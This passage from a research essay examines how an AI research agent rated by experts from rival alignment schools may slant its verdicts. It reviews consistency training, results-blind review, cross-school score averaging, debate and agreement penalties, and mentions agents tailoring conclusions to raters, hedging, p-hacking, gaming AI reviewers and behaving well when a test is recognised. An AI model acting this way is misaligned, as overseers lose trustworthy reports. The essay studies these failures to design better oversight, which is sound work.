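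The method helped least with two biases that resemble the hard cases in research. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, the effect fell only from 67 to 59 points. When the bias came from the order of two options, training barely helped, and Chua and colleagues suspect this was because there was no text for the model to learn to ignore. Similarly, a rater's comments often contain arguments, and a research question written from one school's point of view has no neutral version to train on.

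*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared Chua's method with one that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. With either method, the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, resisted a user's wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to about 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 86.0% to 89.2% with Chua's method and 86.7% with the other.

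In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model answer prompts that contained the cue. A frozen copy of the model saw each prompt without the cue and scored how likely it would have been to write each word of the answer, and training moved the model toward the copy. Across three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with this method and to 11.2% with the older one. The older method also lowered one model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by about 7 at most.

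*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether a model still follows a cue when the cue is right, which none of these three studies did. It used four methods on two small models. The researchers took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones. Changing the training answers to reflect whether the hint was right mostly weakened the effect of training overall.

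If a developer assigns raters at random, the agent should ignore the rater's school anyway, so this loss needn't matter for the school itself. But the agent may also learn to ignore experts' criticism. The developer could make this less likely by keeping the comments in both versions of the prompt and varying only the details that identify the rater, although a comment that reveals the school would still be a cue.

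The training's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its influence, and Chua's method made one model follow wrong hints more often than before training. A method based on reinforcement learning did better on one of the two models. Comments on a report tend to arrive late in a project, so they might still influence an agent trained only on profiles at the start of a task.

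Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with models they had deliberately made sycophantic, which confirmed users' wrong arithmetic. On average, Chua's method raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 10.0 percentage points and the activation method raised it by 18.8. Taken together, several consistency methods had almost no net effect on models that had already been instruction-tuned, but raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the corresponding models that had not. Africa and Mani think the sycophantic models' own answers to neutral prompts already contained the fault. If so, an agent that had learned to favour "yes" from a School A panel would learn through consistency training to give "yes" to everyone.

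Most of these experiments used questions with one correct answer. Research reports are more like the responses that Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave models matching requests about opposing political subjects, such as a critique of Christianity and a critique of Islam, and compared the framing and helpfulness of the responses. Models often criticised one side in detail and hedged about the other, although each response might look defensible on its own.

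Phan's team trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with a judge that compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest score to answers halfway between them. They multiplied that score by one for helpfulness. The model's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness on both sides rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Phan's team used both measures because a model can score well on framing alone by hedging every answer, or on helpfulness alone by arguing whichever side the prompt requests.

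An agent trained only to treat both schools alike could learn the same evasive caution. A research version of this reward would also have to avoid treating the midpoint between two schools as the truth. If an oversight method plainly fails, calling the evidence "mixed" is equally wrong whichever school the rater belongs to.

### Hiding the result from the rater

A developer can instead hide a study's results from the rater. In results-blind review, raters score a study's question and method before seeing its results. Some journals offer a version called a registered report, in which editors accept or reject a study based on its plan and agree to publish accepted studies whatever the result. In psychology, registered reports support their authors' hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do. One possible reason is that results that support the hypothesis help ordinary papers get published,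 but researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Reviewers can score a study without seeing its results, as one group in Mahoney's experiment did, and their scores then can't depend on which side the results favour. But hiding the results doesn't make reviewers agree with one another, so a developer would still have to average many ratings.

Hiding the author is a more familiar kind of blinding, but it solves a different problem. Okike and colleagues sent the same mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. Henry reported in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* that reviewers were more likely to recommend it when it listed two distinguished surgeons as authors. Hiding which company built a research agent might remove a similar advantage, but the rater would still see the agent's conclusion.

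Results-blind review works only if the agent doesn't know the results either. An agent could run an experiment in minutes, find the design that gives the desired result, and submit that design as a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in studies that use language models to label data. Researchers normally preregister a study by publishing their plan before the data exist, but they can always do trial runs on a model that has already been released. The paper therefore proposes that they commit to a plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

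They tested this protocol with 11 set-ups on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. Whenever a set-up produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether the effect persisted on the next model released. It disappeared in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test, 6 of the 7 set-ups that had produced a false effect on the earlier model failed to do so on the new one. The protocol catches tricks that depend on the quirks of one model, but it would miss a choice that favours the same conclusion on every model.

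The protocol suits the oversight example because the dispute is about whether results carry over to stronger models. The agent would commit to a set of attacks and a rule, such as writing "yes" only if the error rate stays below a stated level, and the developer would then run the plan on the next model. Raters from both schools could argue about the rule before either side knew the verdict. The developer should also apply the rule itself, because the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested often wrote rules into their plans and then left them out of their conclusions.

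Raters can still favour their own school when they score a plan. A School B rater might mark down any study of current models, and an agent could learn to propose the experiments that each school likes. Results-blind scoring also can't reward noticing something unexpected, carrying out the plan carefully or interpreting the findings well. The next model may be far weaker than the systems that worry School B, so the rule can't determine the whole verdict.

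In the worked example, a reward that ignores the verdict leaves the agent's verdicts unchanged at 25% "yes", 50% "mixed" and 25% "no". Perfectly hiding the rater's school works better if raters notice the overreach, because accurate verdicts then rise to 82%. If raters miss it, the two kinds of blinding give the same result, but results-blind review doesn't require hiding the rater's school from the agent.

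A developer could combine a results-blind score for the plan with a less heavily weighted score for the finished report. If the report's score made up 28% of the reward, training at β = 5 would affect the verdict as much as training on the report alone at β = 1.4. In the earlier example of an agent that knew its rater's school, the share of accurate verdicts peaked, at 55%, near β = 1.4. Nobody knows whether a real agent would show such a peak, or where it would be.

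## Having other schools rate the work

Hiding the rater's school stops working once the agent picks up a cue to it. In cross-school rating, raters from another school score the report, either instead of raters from the school it may favour or alongside them. This leaves the cues in place but is meant to make them useless to the agent. How well it works depends on how the developer combines the scores.

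### Combining the scores

A developer could have a School B rater score every study that a School A researcher commissions. But an agent that works out this rule can use the same cues as before, since signs of a School A commissioner now predict a School B rater. In the invented oversight example, where "mixed" is the accurate verdict, "no" then earns 1.2, "mixed" 1.0 and "yes" 0.2. Training at β = 5 brings "no" to 57% of reports, the same share that "yes" reached with a known School A rater. The agent still tailors its work, but now to School B. The School A researcher might trust the result more because it goes against what they hoped to hear.

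If a rater from each school scores every report and the developer averages the two scores, the agent earns 0.7 for "yes" or "no" and 1.0 for "mixed". A blinded agent expects the same rewards when it thinks either school equally likely. But with averaging, the agent gains nothing from knowing who is scoring.

Averaging does not always favour the middle answer. Suppose the method does carry over to stronger models, so that "yes" has a quality of 1.0, "mixed" 0.7 and "no" 0.4. With the same match bonus of 0.5, the School A rater gives "yes" 1.5 and the School B rater gives it 0.5, while both give "mixed" 0.7. "Yes" averages 1.0, so averaging still favours the true answer.

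A more cautious developer might use the lower of the two schools' scores, so that every report has to satisfy both. When "mixed" is accurate, this discourages slanting more strongly than averaging does, because "yes" and "no" each earn only 0.2. But when "yes" is accurate, it earns only School B's 0.5, while hedging with "mixed" earns 0.7. The table shows how often the agent gives the accurate verdict after training at β = 5.

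| Score used in training | "Mixed" is accurate | "Yes" is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| School A's | 42% | 96% |
| School B's | 42% | 7% |
| Average of the two | 82% | 67% |
| Lower of the two | 98% | 15% |

A rule that gives each school a veto rewards false balance whenever one school is right. It would suit a developer who was confident that the evidence was mixed, but that developer would have little need for the raters.

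Averaging can also reward hedging. Suppose raters add a to a verdict that agrees with their school and subtract c from one that opposes it. An accurate "yes" then averages 1 − (c − a)/2, and its lower score is 1 − c. The hedge, at 0.7, beats it under the lowest-score rule when c is above 0.3, and under averaging when c exceeds a by more than 0.6. Averaging is most likely to reward hedging when raters are like Mahoney's, who marked down unwelcome results without marking up welcome ones.

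Averaging also fails when one school reacts much more strongly than the other. If School B's bonus exceeds School A's by more than 0.6, "no" gets the highest average score even when "mixed" is accurate. Rescaling each school's scores to the same spread would help, but it would also reduce the influence of a school that reacted strongly because it had noticed something serious.

The developer has to average within each school before averaging across schools. A plain average over nine School A raters and one School B rater gives "yes" a score of 1.1, higher than "mixed". But weighting every school equally means someone must decide which groups count as schools, and a group of a dozen people would count as much as one of several hundred.

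### What distant raters can contribute

Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from diverse professional networks instead of only excluding those closest to the authors. They base this on the scoring gap that remained when they left co-authors out. They did not test mixed panels.

Raters from another school often know less about the work. An expert in agent foundations may not notice a badly run training experiment, and an experimentalist may not notice a gap in a proof. Averaging the ratings cancels the match bonuses, but the incentive to report the accurate verdict comes from raters who notice overreach. If one of the two raters misses it entirely, "yes" and "no" each average 0.85 instead of 0.7, and the share of accurate "mixed" reports falls from 82% to 68%.

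On the other hand, a rater from a rival school has a motive to look for overstated claims. Mahoney's reviewers were much more likely to spot a mistake in the manuscript when they disliked its results. A School B rater who knows less about a method may still be the first to ask whether the report claims too much for it.

The same motive can lead rivals to mark down sound work. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by Balietti and colleagues (2016) in which people judged one another's creative work. When the researchers increased the competition, reviews became more self-serving and reviewers disagreed more often. Alignment schools compete for funding, recruits and influence over what laboratories do, so a rater may see a good report for the other side as a loss for their own. The lowest-score rule is especially vulnerable because one hostile rater can give a report a low final score.

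The other obstacle is expert time, because adding a second school doubles the rating hours. Conference records collected in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggest that senior judgement is the hardest part of reviewing to expand. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 60% and the number of listed reviewers doubled. The number of listed area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, grew by only 32%. These counts don't measure how many hours anyone worked.

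The burden would be heaviest for a small school, which would have to supply as many ratings as a large one. The developer can reduce it by collecting each school's ratings once, fitting a reward model to them, and asking the experts to check only a sample of later reports.

### Judges with opposing beliefs

No one appears to have trained a research agent on the combined scores of rival schools. The closest experiments are on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who is right. Debate lets a judge hear the opposing case rather than adding a judge who holds the opposing view, but some of these experiments did use judges with opposing beliefs, and one also used panels of judges.

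For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after a three-round exchange with AI advisers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the others, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

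Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy ended at 60.0%, slightly below where it began. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, about 60% of them abandoned it. This is a concern for reports with a single author, because a rater who reads one slanted report is in much the same position as those judges.

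In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The experiments covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, each with one true and one false statement for the judges to choose between. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, which made the false statement more attractive. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the two statements.

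Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Panels did best when they combined their answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so even the best panels were far from reliable. The human judges were also not experts in these subjects. A researcher who has defended a position for years may be harder to persuade, or may be better at spotting weak arguments on either side.

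No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. Debate helped some AI judges and may have harmed others. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minorities were more confident. In diverse panels, this pattern reversed. This is some support for mixing schools if raters will discuss the work. It is also a reason to collect their scores before the discussion, because afterward the average may only reflect the view that prevailed.

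### AI models as stand-ins for other schools

Using AI raters would remove most of the cost. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports paying about 5.8 cents per review for 23,652 reviews. AI reviews can also be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with well-paid expert reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct.

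But a panel also needs its members to make different mistakes, however good each one is. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. They compared the models with the human reviewers at each stage, from independent review through the authors' rebuttal and discussion to the final decision.

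Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors, and their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers then had nine AI models make the final decision on each paper. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they saw AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they saw human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, reminders of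 missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

This study compares the models with human judgement, which is noisy, and its main count of missed weaknesses gives models no credit for valid problems that only they raised. The models may therefore be better reviewers than these figures suggest. These limitations are less likely to explain the correlation between the models' errors, because other studies also find it on tasks with clearer right answers.

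Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many such judges a developer adds, n cannot exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

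The formula also shows why adding raters from a second school can help more than adding raters from the first. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a school and none between schools, four raters from School A are worth 1.8 independent raters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. Two raters from each school are worth 2.9, because the average correlation between their errors is only 0.13. Real schools share some errors, which would narrow the advantage.

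Models from rival companies don't seem to differ the way schools do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

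A panel of models can nonetheless look independent. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models ranked the same 150 papers, and the correlations between models were only 0.15 to 0.66. Models that often disagree about which paper is better can still overlook the same flaws.

Pooling raters may not catch a verdict that claims too much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tested 11 models on 200 papers containing 717 known issues. The best single model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the issues, and all 11 together found 90%. But all 11 missed 21 of the 131 issues with claims made in prose, a larger share than for any other kind of issue. These were mathematical papers, so a reader could compare the text with the proofs. A reader can't do that with a verdict about models that do not exist yet.

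A developer can instruct a model to judge as a member of School B would, which is a better way to represent that school than choosing a model from a different company. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges. After debate, these AI judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for the human judges. This is encouraging for accuracy but weaker evidence that the models rated as those people would have, since they avoided many of the people's mistakes.

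The more direct method is to fit a reward model to real ratings from School B members, as Gu and colleagues did for individual raters. The model would reproduce School B's leaning along with its expertise, and that leaning is needed for averaging to cancel School A's. It would probably also have the general blind spots of its underlying language model, whichever school's ratings it was trained on.

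An agent trained on AI ratings would also learn tricks that raise its scores, without anyone asking it to. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Human panels may also be losing some of their variety, if members of different schools draft their comments with the same AI tools. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compared the individual criticisms in over 400,000 conference and journal reviews and found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike.

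### Penalising agreement

A developer can also correct the reward and leave the panel as it is. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for this. They require that training not make answers agree with the user's stance more often than they did under the base policy. Of the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the ordinary trained policy by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

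The solution multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, exp(−βλ), and rescales the rest. Training on the reward r − λA has exactly this effect. To find λ, recall that m₁ and m₀ are the average weights that training gives to answers that agree and answers that don't. Agreement returns to its base rate when exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = max{0, log(m₁ / m₀) / β}

If training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. Otherwise, agreement ends up at the same level as before training. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training still favours the better-argued answers both among those that agree and among those that disagree. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy that meets the condition is as close to the result of ordinary training.

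The guarantee does not cover agreement that was already in the base policy, so that agreement remains. Finding a separate λ for every prompt takes too much compute at scale, so the practical version uses a single λ for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average.

In the oversight example with a known School A rater, m₁ is about 403 and m₀ about 100, so λ is about 0.28. The penalty lowers the share of reports in which the agent writes "yes" from 57% to 25% and raises the share with "mixed" from 42% to 74%. But "no" still falls from 25% to under 1%, because the penalty removes the reward for agreeing but not the punishment for disagreeing. The pattern is reversed for a School B rater, so a swap test would still find "yes" in 25% of reports for one school and under 1% for the other.

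If "yes" were the accurate verdict, the same penalty would still hold "yes" at 25% and teach the agent to hedge. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty only to prompts in which the user's stance is false. A developer can assemble such prompts for trivia, but when two schools disagree on a question, nobody can say in advance which prompts contain a false stance.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward. Then they asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, drew up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The feedback followed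 the user's opinion more closely as the number of answers rose under the original reward, but followed it less under the corrected reward. They did not train the chat model on the new reward, so it had no chance to learn to write sycophantic answers that the probe would miss.

Shapira and colleagues warn that a stance often shows only in selective framing, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Agreement with a school is even harder to define than agreement with a user, because the rater may have said nothing about the question, members of a school differ, and a report's conclusion can be "mixed" while its citations and emphasis all favour one side. A detector that reacted to a school's vocabulary would penalise any accurate report on that school's topics.

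Cross-school ratings offer a way around the definition. Let r_A and r_B be the scores that the two schools give a report. The difference r_A − r_B measures how much better School A likes it, whether because of its verdict, its sources or its tone. Subtracting half of this difference from School A's score gives

r_A − (r_A − r_B)/2 = (r_A + r_B)/2

which is the average of the two scores. Averaging is therefore an agreement penalty in which the rival raters act as the detector. Unlike a single penalty on "yes", it also cancels the punishment for disagreeing, as long as the two schools' biases are about equally strong.

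When both schools make the same mistake, it creates no difference between their ratings, so comparing the ratings does not correct it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies which share assumptions and methods tend to be wrong together. Counting them as independent evidence can lead to an overconfident conclusion about a system's safety, even if each study is sound within its stated uncertainty. Approval from two rival schools has the same weakness. Both might accept an experiment in which the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and the agent would learn to run more experiments like it.
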